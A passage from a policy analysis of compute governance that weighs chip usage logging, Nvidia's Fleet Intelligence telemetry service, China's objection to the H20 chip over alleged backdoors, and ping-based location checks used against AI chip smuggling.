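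| 52 million (end of 2026, if growth held) | about 400 | 40 |

The estimated staffing therefore still looks manageable, especially for the largest runs. The estimate could be several times too low if each check takes longer than Shavit assumed, but even 2,000 inspectors would cost little compared with the chips they check.

The workload in later years depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the limit rose at that rate while the stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the number of checks would fall by almost half each year. But if the rule is meant to stop anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. Epoch estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate,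 the number of checks would grow nearly eightfold a year, and Shavit's system would soon become unaffordable.

### Which parts exist now

Some of the hardware security that Shavit's design needs is already on the market. Nvidia's GPUs offer confidential computing, which protects data and code while the chip is using them and could block unapproved programs. But no vendor sells chips whose firmware saves weight snapshots for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a separate security processor in less than two years and retrofit it to existing chips. This processor could save the snapshots, and a protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

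Retrofitting chips already sold matters more now than it did in 2023. Shavit worried then about the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, many without the necessary security features, and hoped they would matter less as faster chips replaced them. Vendors have since sold millions more without snapshot firmware. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

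The firmware would also have to distinguish AI training from other scientific work done on the same chips, such as climate modeling. Shavit knew of no simple way to do this. Until someone found one, operators would have to exempt some chips from logging, and the verifier could check only the rest. Kimpson's power monitor is a step toward making this distinction.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud made some progress on checking transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model temporarily performs better on data it has just seen, so a verifier can test a checkpoint for this effect to see whether the model trained on the data in the transcript. The researchers' procedures, which also fix the random seed in advance, caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the tests covered only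 language models and single attacks, not combinations. It lists scaling such methods and making them resistant to cheating as unsolved problems.

The trusted clusters do not exist either, and Scher and Thiergart call them "a tall order". Each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the machines. Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip, so every new type would require another agreement.

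Physical inspection is the part most ready for use. Ansari rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. According to a study that Ansari cites, a more demanding audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet feasible. Inspectors could already count chips and check serial numbers, but there would be no snapshot hashes for them to read. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors could confirm that the chips stayed off.

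Finally, random sampling requires a directory of who owns each chip, and no international body keeps one. Shavit considered a directory feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so governments could count chips at the source and track each sale. At present, outsiders have to use company revenues and analysts' reports to estimate even how many chips are sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 461,000 to 638,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025. The gap between those two figures is larger than the 100,000 chips in the earlier example's data center.

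## Nvidia's fleet monitoring service as a working example of upload

Nvidia already runs a service that receives usage data from data-center GPUs about once a minute, though no vendor sells chips with Shavit's snapshot firmware. Nvidia previewed the service in December 2025 as an optional tool that customers would install to monitor their chips' health. It released the tool for free in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the service now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of the chips in use, since even by the lower of Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold four times as many B300 chips in one quarter of 2025.

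On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, which had been optional, to combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

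### How a reading reaches Nvidia

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, the GPU's driver supplies readings to NVML, a software library for querying Nvidia hardware. Another program, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), gathers the readings from NVML, and the agent collects them from DCGM. The agent also reads the state of the server's processor, memory, disks and network. It then checks whether each component is healthy and prepares the results for export.

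Much of this software is older than the service. According to TechSpot, DCGM already gave engineers detailed diagnostics on each machine but had no central display. Nvidia built the agent on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program, and released the code as *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) under an open-source license. Customers can read the code to see exactly what the agent collects before they install it.

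To enroll a server, the customer creates a token in its Nvidia account. The agent exchanges the token for credentials, then sends its data over an encrypted connection to Nvidia-hosted servers. The customer sees the results on a web dashboard, where a new machine appears within one to five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

Nvidia's *Configuration* page gives the default intervals and the limits within which the operator can change them:

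| Task | Default interval | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Check components and take readings | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Export data to Nvidia | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Update the inventory of hardware and software | 1 hour | 5 minutes or longer |
| Check the firmware by attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer |

Even the slowest export setting would be fast enough for the 58-day training run in the earlier example. The load on the server is also small, at under 500 megabytes of memory and under 1% of processor time, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page.

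The readings include each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use, errors and utilization. They show when a chip was busy, but they are a poor guide to how many operations it performed. In Nvidia's tools, GPU utilization means the share of time the chip was running any program, but the earlier FLOP estimate needs the share of peak speed. The chip in that example worked at 40% of its peak, but Nvidia's tools could have shown 100% utilization for the same hour. A verifier who confused the two figures would estimate 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 1.44×10¹⁸. DCGM can also measure how busy the chip's matrix-arithmetic units are, which is closer to what a verifier needs. However, an operator can turn off these profiling readings, and Nvidia's sample configuration does so.

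A broken connection can leave a permanent gap in Nvidia's copy of the data. By default the agent retries a failed export three times, and each export covers only the previous minute. The server itself keeps readings for 24 hours, so an inspector who went to the machine right after a three-day outage would find only the last day of data. This weakness comes from the settings rather than the design, since the operator can lengthen all of these periods.

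### How the service checks firmware

Attestation follows a separate path. As Nvidia explains in its release post, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. The agent forwards this evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the customer sees on the dashboard.

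Passing the attestation check is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU had approved firmware at the time of the check. It is weak evidence that the usage readings are accurate, because Nvidia describes a chip signature only for the attestation evidence. The readings pass through a driver, two other programs and the agent, all on a server the operator fully controls. An operator could modify the open-source agent to report that chips were idle while they were training a model, and the firmware would still pass the check. To prevent this, the firmware would have to sign the usage record inside the chip, before any of the operator's software could change it.

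Fleet Intelligence's firmware attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, according to Nvidia's *DEB Installation* page. The service accepts Hopper chips such as the H100 without attestation. For these chips, Nvidia's only evidence that the GPU exists is the agent's report, so reporting a false inventory would require only software.

### Estimating where a chip is

Fleet Intelligence can also help locate a chip, which is a different task from logging its use. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia's software could indicate which country a chip was in. The software does this by measuring how long messages take to travel between the customer's machine and Nvidia's servers.

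Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the question must come from within 1,000 kilometers. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by having another machine answer in its place. The method therefore depends on a signature that only the right chip can produce.

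Nvidia did not confirm this ability at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. A year later, EconoTimes described the service as using these delays, along with telemetry, to judge whether chips were at authorized sites. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That error corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time.

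The dashboard also sorts machines into "compute zones", groups of servers in the same place. These labels are weaker evidence, because whoever enrolls a server can type them in. A verifier should treat them as part of the operator's declaration.

### How much data 100,000 chips would send

Whether a network could carry continuous uploads from so many chips depends almost entirely on the type of record. The figures below are for 100,000 chips, before compression, and use assumed sizes and intervals for illustration.

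| Record | Assumed size and frequency | Data per day | Average speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings every second | Fifty 8-byte readings per chip | 3.5 TB | 320 Mbit/s |
| Readings every minute | Fifty 8-byte readings per chip | 58 GB | 5.3 Mbit/s |
| Signed hourly summary | 500 bytes per chip | 1.2 GB | 0.11 Mbit/s |
| Full memory snapshots | 80 GB each, 0.1 per chip per day | 800 TB | 74 Gbit/s |
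| Hashes of those snapshots | 32 bytes each | 320 kB | 30 bit/s |

The first row assumes that 100,000 chips each produce 50 readings per second at 8 bytes per reading, for a total of 40 megabytes per second. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry 108 terabytes a day, so these readings would use about 3% of it. Real exports also include names and timestamps. If these raised each reading from 8 bytes to 100, the total would be 43 terabytes a day, which would still fit on the same connection. Compression would reduce the total because many readings barely change from one second to the next.

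Measurements from a real supercomputer give a similar result. *M100 ExaData* (Borghesi et al., 2023) presents two and a half years of monitoring data from Marconi100, an Italian machine with 980 servers and 3,920 Nvidia GPUs. The data total 49.9 terabytes before compression, or about 55 gigabytes a day. That is 14 megabytes per GPU per day, compared with 35 in the first row of the table. At Marconi100's rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce 1.4 terabytes a day, even with job records and readings from the building's cooling and power systems included.

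Uploading full memory snapshots would take far more capacity, filling more than seven 10-gigabit connections around the clock and 292 petabytes of storage a year. The table assumes the 80 gigabytes of memory in an H100. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, which would raise the total to 2.9 petabytes a day. A company that can afford 100,000 chips could probably buy the connections, but the uploads would give an outsider pieces of its model's weights. Shavit's design avoids both the large uploads and the disclosure of weights by leaving the snapshots with the operator and sending only hashes.

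Raw network traffic is even harder to send. At the slowest rate Baker and colleagues calculate, a single tap still produces 8.6 petabytes a day, more than ten times as much as the snapshots from all 100,000 chips.

Bandwidth therefore limits the upload of full snapshots and raw traffic, but not of ordinary readings, summaries or hashes. Data volume limits on-site retrieval in much the same way. An inspector who came every 90 days could take the hourly summaries (108 gigabytes) on a memory stick and the readings taken every second on eleven 30-terabyte drives, but the snapshots would need 2,400 such drives. For the bulkiest records, it makes more sense to analyze the data inside the data center than to move them by either method.

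Server storage is not a serious constraint for ordinary readings either. At one reading per second, an eight-GPU server would produce about 276 megabytes a day, or 101 gigabytes a year, so an ordinary disk could hold several years of readings. Nvidia's default retention period of 24 hours suits an engineer looking for a recent fault, and an inspection regime could require a much longer one at little extra expense.

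### What it lacks as a compliance system

Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence for maintenance, and customers decide which servers to enroll, which readings to send and how often. They can also switch off attestation in the configuration file, stop the agent or uninstall it with one command. A firewall rule can cut off the data too, and Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page lists blocked connections among the ordinary faults. These controls make sense for a maintenance tool, because an administrator needs to be able to remove software that causes trouble.

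Nothing happens to the chips when reports stop. The agent can only read data, and Nvidia denied in its December 2025 preview that its GPUs contain kill switches. The dashboard shows the machine as offline, which could mean it is broken, under repair, disconnected or being smuggled. Fleet Intelligence has no equivalent of the strict acknowledgment rule that Baker and colleagues describe, so people would have to impose any penalty for missing reports.

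The tool also collects no data on chips that nobody enrolls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional service might therefore do little against smugglers. The new requirement for neoclouds partly addresses this problem. If a company has to enroll every GPU it buys, a diverted chip should either disappear from the inventory or show up in the wrong place. The requirement does not cover operators in the United States, where many of the largest training clusters are. Its stated purpose is to fight smuggling, so a neocloud could comply fully while training a model far above a treaty's limit.

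Some features would nevertheless be useful to a verifier. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* page explains that a customer can let another organization view its data. Nvidia intended this mainly for cloud providers that help customers with faults, but an auditor could have the same access. The customer can also request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, according to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature protects the finished report from editing, but not from false readings that the agent sent earlier.

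Nvidia normally keeps the data for a year, and customers can change this period too, according to Nvidia's *Settings* page. They can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time. According to the release notes, the service keeps an audit trail of these removals, and the machines still appear in inventory reports. An auditor could use these records to ask where each missing machine went.

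The same agent can also support on-site retrieval. In offline mode, it writes readings to files on the server instead of sending them, and an inspector could copy those files. But the files are in ordinary text formats that an operator could edit. The operator also has to start the recording and set how long it lasts. For an inspector to rely on the files, the chip would have to sign and number each entry, as in the hourly record described at the start.

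### The vendor as recipient

In some respects, Nvidia is well placed to receive usage logs. It controls the keys behind the chips' signatures and knows which firmware versions are genuine. It has also run hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, so its engineers know what normal operation and common faults look like. The monitoring service collects anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures. A regulator that built its own system would need Nvidia's help with most of this.

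A vendor can also put pressure on operators in ways a foreign regulator may not be able to, by refusing to supply more chips or withholding the status that helps a cloud company win business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. An operator that expects to buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to keep the agent running.

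The main difficulty is that Nvidia would be informing on its own customers. IREN, a data-center company, was among the first to test Fleet Intelligence. In May 2026 Nvidia and IREN became partners in a plan to build five gigawatts of AI data centers, according to a headline from Carroll, editor of Converge Digest. There is no sign that either company has misused the service. But if IREN's readings ever suggested a violation, Nvidia would have to weigh reporting it to the authorities against the risk of losing a very large amount of business.

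Nvidia's incentive to help enforce a rule also depends on the rule. A smuggling scandal could cost it export licenses, so it has some reason to look for diverted chips even though it profits from the original sale. It also faces political pressure. ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026) reported that Nvidia announced the neocloud requirement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear in Congress. Nvidia has also set up a board committee to oversee export compliance. A cap on training would be different, because Nvidia would be helping to enforce a rule that could reduce demand for its main product.

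Export law penalizes Nvidia for some illegal sales, but no law requires it to search customers' telemetry for oversized training runs or to tell the public what it finds. A legislature could create such a duty, much as US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions by their own customers. A stronger arrangement would send the records to the verifier and Nvidia at the same time, so Nvidia could not withhold them. The agent's design makes this fairly easy, since whoever enrolls a server specifies the address that receives the data. The verifier would still need Nvidia's reference values to check the firmware, and foreign operators might object to sending data to either recipient.

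If AI chips sent their usage logs to the vendor, some vendors would be monitoring themselves. Google designs AI chips called TPUs and trains its own models on large numbers of them in its own data centers, so it would be both the company under scrutiny and the only one to see the evidence. Nvidia has the same problem on a smaller scale. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, one of the six runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier table, and no outsider would have learned of that run from logs uploaded to the vendor. When a vendor trains models on its own chips, the logs have to go to a regulator or an independent auditor, or stay where an inspector can collect them.

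## What uploaded telemetry reveals, and China's objection to the H20 chip

In July 2025 China accused Nvidia of selling it a chip, the H20, that outsiders could track and switch off. The dispute was not about usage logs, but outsiders can learn more from a usage log than from a chip's location, so a government that objects to tracking would probably also object to uploads of those logs.

### The H20 dispute

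Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, within US export limits. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it now needed a license to sell the chip there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton then introduced a bill to require location verification for export-controlled chips, and in July Washington reversed its decision on the H20. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, linked Cotton's bill to China's subsequent objection to the chip.

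On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its owner's controls. In the statement TRT World (2025) quoted, the CAC said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. China Daily (2025) reported that the CAC asked Nvidia for supporting documents.

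Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). The following week it published a longer answer in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. The post was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. In it, Nvidia called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, but approved of monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to run.

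The CAC gave little detail about its claim. A reader's comment under Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, who doubted there was a deliberate backdoor because of this lack of detail. Tracking a chip by timing its replies is feasible, but that does not mean the H20 contained such a function.

Nvidia could not easily prove that the H20 had no backdoor. The Sun (Malaysia) reported that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", and that Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked media account, said hardware backdoors could allow remote shutdown. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and nobody can examine them all and rule out a hidden function. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.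 They are writing about states that must show they are not breaking the rules, but a vendor accused of hiding a backdoor has the same problem.

Chinese authorities then discouraged purchases without announcing a general ban. In August they sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Regulators also questioned Tencent and ByteDance about their orders. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production as China Scrutiny Intensifies* reported that Nvidia told suppliers to suspend work on the chip. In September the CAC told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

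Much the same happened with the H200, a more powerful chip that President Trump agreed in late 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy. The Standard reported that in January 2026 Chinese customs authorities told their agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that China was preparing a softer policy that would let private companies buy the chip for commercial use but bar purchases by the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies.

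By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 17 it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but did not explain why.

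It is hard to tell how much of China's objection to the H20 was about security. The stricter treatment of government users fits a real fear of tracking or sabotage. But Beijing also wanted to reduce its dependence on US technology, and officials reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. ICT Business' *China Warns Again on Security Issues Using Nvidia AI Chips* traces some of the pressure on H20 buyers to a remark by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

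Commercial buyers seem to have worried less than Beijing did. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Companies that expected Washington to switch off their machines would be unlikely to pay that much. Beijing had other reasons to restrict the chips, so we can't tell from this case whether a state would reject uploads on security grounds alone. But it suggests that a proposal for tracking, even in a bill that has not passed, is enough to give a government grounds for complaint.

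### What a usage log gives away

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the bill it campaigns for, arguing that a location check reveals nothing about the models a chip is training. It adds that power readings, which operators already collect, could reveal training schedules. The group cites no study for this, but the claim is plausible for a large training run.

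In the 58-day example, 100,000 chips work in step, so their readings rise and fall together. Anyone with hourly records for each chip could use this pattern to identify and count the chips in the run. The same records would show when the run started, each failure that forced a restart, and the day it ended. A competitor could then guess when to expect a new model. Inference activity instead follows demand, so its daily peaks hint at where customers live and its monthly growth hints at revenue. A sudden rise in activity at a defense ministry's data center might itself be useful intelligence.

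Kimpson's current sensor detected even disguised training, so a spy with the same signal could tell when a company was training. However, Kimpson had a sensor on the cable and a recording of the machine's permitted work. Someone who receives uploaded telemetry once a minute has neither, but may also have readings of memory use and network traffic, which Kimpson did not use.

Measurements taken frequently enough can even reveal a model's design. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022) placed a $3 magnetic sensor by a GPU's power cable while the GPU answered a single query. Each type of layer in the network left a recognizable trace, so a trained classifier could identify the layers. An optimization step then found layer sizes that were consistent with one another. The method recovered the structure of many networks in detail, but the attacker had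 to know the size of the input and get a sensor next to the machine. The method also depends on changes within a single query, which a one-minute average would hide.

The timing of training steps falls between these extremes. In each step the chips process a batch of data and then exchange results, which usually makes their power draw dip. If a step takes ten seconds, the recipient needs readings at least every five seconds to follow the cycle. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second performs 10²¹ in a ten-second step. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch is 10²¹ ÷ 6, or about 1.7×10²⁰. A batch of 50 million tokens would imply 3.3 trillion weights, and a batch of 100 million would imply 1.7 trillion. To work out the number of weights, the recipient therefore has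 to learn the batch size some other way.

Even a run's total compute, which the verifier needs to enforce a limit, gives a rough idea of the model's size. If a developer used 5×10²⁶ FLOP and followed the common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, the model would have about 2 trillion weights. At 100 tokens per weight, it would have about 0.9 trillion. Outsiders can often estimate such totals anyway, as Epoch AI did for the six models in the earlier table. The total is most sensitive during the run, which is also when a verifier needs it most if it wants to stop the run.

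### Exposure by upload and by visit

If an inspector copies every hourly record and takes the copy away, the verifier gets the same information as from an upload. The main difference is that the records may be up to 90 days old when they leave the building, which makes them much less useful to a competitor planning a product launch or a foreign intelligence service following events at a military site. The operator can also check exactly what is on the inspector's drive before it leaves.

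Continuous upload collects many operators' logs in one place. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that a tracking system could "do more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them". Hoefer, a government relations strategist, was writing about location, but a central store of usage logs would be a more valuable target. An intruder who broke into the verifier would learn which sites in every participating country were busy, and when, instead of learning about only one operator. Retrieved logs create the same risk if the inspectorate keeps them all in one archive. Inspectors can avoid it by reading the logs inside the data center and taking away only their conclusions.

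Attackers could also get in through the software that sends the logs. Nvidia's monitoring agent runs on every enrolled server, and although it only reads data, it needs updates. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product, and as many as 18,000 customers received it. An operator could reduce this risk by reviewing each update before installing it, but would then run older software for longer.

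An inspector walking through a data center sees things that usage counters don't record, such as how the operator arranges its racks and cooling, which suppliers it uses, who works there and how the guards behave. An inspector could also plant a device or recruit an employee. The host knows when the inspector is in the building and can limit these risks with escorts, covered equipment and searches. Two-day visits every quarter expose the site for eight days a year, while an upload connection is open every day.

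Whether continuous upload or on-site retrieval is worse for the operator depends on the site. A commercial cloud company already gives tours to customers and auditors, and may care more about a rival seeing its workload in real time. A military laboratory may find both a permanent outside connection and any foreign visitor intolerable. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less to see.

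### What each protection costs

An operator can make its reports less revealing in several ways, most of which also make them weaker evidence.

- **Totals for the whole site** hide which chips worked together. But a site with 100,000 chips performs 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP in a busy month, so its total passes the example treaty's limit of 10²⁶ even if every job is small and legal. The verifier would need more detail to tell one large run from a thousand small ones.
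- **Longer intervals** hide training steps and short failures at almost no cost to the verifier, because hourly totals are enough to add up a run's computation. Monthly totals also hide the start date, but they throw away most of the speed that makes an upload worth having.
- **Delayed release** protects current activity, but with a delay of 30 days an upload is no faster than monthly visits.

Some store-and-forward designs send only hashes, but a hash can reveal the contents of a short record. For example, a utilization figure in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so a recipient who knows the rest of the entry can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the chip has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and the operator discloses that number only when the verifier asks to see the entry.

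The operator could send the hash of each hourly entry immediately, then either send the entry itself 60 days later or show it to an inspector on site. The hash prevents the operator from changing the entry undetected, and the delay means competitors gain little from it. The entries can prove a past violation, but they become available too late to interrupt one.

A one-way channel prevents outsiders from sending commands through it, such as a shutdown order, because the operator's side has no receiver. It usually relies on a data diode, hardware that can carry data in only one direction. But the operator can't receive acknowledgments either, so it doesn't know which records to resend and has to send everything more than once or accept some gaps. The verifier also can't send the chip a fresh random number to sign, or locate the chip by timing its replies.

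Open firmware lets the operator's own engineers check what the chip reports. Harack and colleagues recommend making the verification equipment transparent but keeping the content of the tests secret, so the equipment can be open without showing a cheat what to prepare for. The operator still has to confirm that the chip runs the published code, and open software can't rule out a hidden function in the silicon, which is what Yuyuan Tantian alleged.

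The operator could encrypt the detailed log with jointly held keys, so that any two of three parties (the operator, the verifier and a neutral body) can open it. The verifier could then read the log against the operator's wishes only by convincing the neutral body that it had good reason. This takes time, and both sides have to trust the neutral body. The Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, split each key between two agencies, but this did little to reassure people who distrusted the US government, because both agencies belonged to it.

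### Whether every reporting channel is a backdoor

Nvidia's main example of why built-in access fails is the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read private messages. The comparison is strongest for designs that let an outsider read data or control the chip. It is weaker for a signed count of operations, which gives nobody access to the weights or to customers' prompts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar argument about location checks, which it describes as documented, under the owner's control and unable to disable anything. It also points out that, under its own text, the Chip Security Act does not require kill switches.

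Some proposals for usage logs include something close to a kill switch. In Baker and colleagues' strict design, whoever sends the acknowledgments can disable a chip by withholding them. China's complaint about remote shutdown would fairly describe this design. A reader of Schneier's post noticed the same problem with the alleged H20 feature, which would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely in a server farm that blocks outside connections.

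Owner control also only partly answers the backdoor concern. Reports that the owner can switch off or edit are not a backdoor, but they are not much use as evidence. Consent means less when the vendor makes it a condition of doing business. In 2025 Nvidia defended itself on the grounds that its software was optional, but it has since decided to make its monitoring service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

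The best reply to the objection is a design that lets the operator stop reports but not falsify them undetected. The operator can read every outgoing message and unplug the cable at any time, and the chips keep working. The chip signs and numbers each entry, so the verifier can detect any change or gap. The channel gives outsiders no control over the hardware, and the penalty for a gap never comes from the chip but from a law or treaty, after people have had a chance to ask what happened.

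Location reporting is still surveillance, and a government may refuse it for that reason alone. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund tries to reassure critics that under the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That might satisfy an American cloud company, but a Chinese ministry would notice that the company holding the data is American and must obey American courts.

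## Remote pings versus physical inspection in US export enforcement

US export enforcement officials want to know where AI chips are, not what they compute. Location checks are still relevant to usage logs because researchers have compared the cost of pinging AI chips over a network with the cost of sending someone to inspect them.

The checks are a response to smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because indictments and press investigations have exposed only an unknown share of the schemes. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening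 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a message from a known place. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through a data center's walls, as Transformer notes. A check would go roughly as follows:

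1. The vendor issues a firmware update that lets the chip answer location requests, using a secret key stored inside it.
2. The vendor sets up landmark servers at known places near large data centers, and the chip's owner registers the site where the chip will run.
3. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
5. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and works out the greatest distance from which the reply could have come.

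The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds delay. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also adds delay, which loosens the limit on how far away the chip could be.

A landmark server in Singapore could ping a chip that is supposed to be across the strait in Johor, in southern Malaysia. At the speed of light in fiber, a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. Sanya, on China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds at best. The server could therefore accept any reply that arrives in under 10 milliseconds and still have a wide margin.

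A site in Hanoi would be harder to check because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometers away, a difference of under two milliseconds in ping time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of smuggling.

A smuggler can cheat a ping-based location check by using private fiber and fast connections, which make a distant chip seem closer than it would over the ordinary internet. This works only if the landmark's time limit is generous. Even a radio signal traveling in a straight line at the speed of light would take 13 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Sanya and back, so it would miss a 10-millisecond limit. Someone who takes over a landmark server can also falsify the times.

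A stolen key is a more serious problem, because a machine in Singapore that held the key could respond to pings in place of a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract these keys. They propose instead identifying each GPU by small quirks in its hardware. Their prototype recognized GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

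Vendors would not need to redesign their chips to support pings. The chips already have the communication hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, so a firmware update should be enough. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

Remote pings can't reach a chip before it is installed, because a chip in a shipping crate or warehouse has no power or network connection. Much smuggling happens at this stage. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. Pings also couldn't have reached the roughly 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 if they were still in their boxes.

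A deadline for the first ping would narrow the gap. If every exported chip had to respond to a ping from its registered site within 60 days, BIS would have a list of missing chips on day 61, though by then those chips could have been running in China for weeks.

### What CSET's cost comparison found

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of how well location checks could support export controls. As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered five families of methods:

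- Physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips
- Mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to the inspector
- Video inspections
- Inventory management tools
- Geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

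The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two that qualified. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. But Feldgoise said pings have serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

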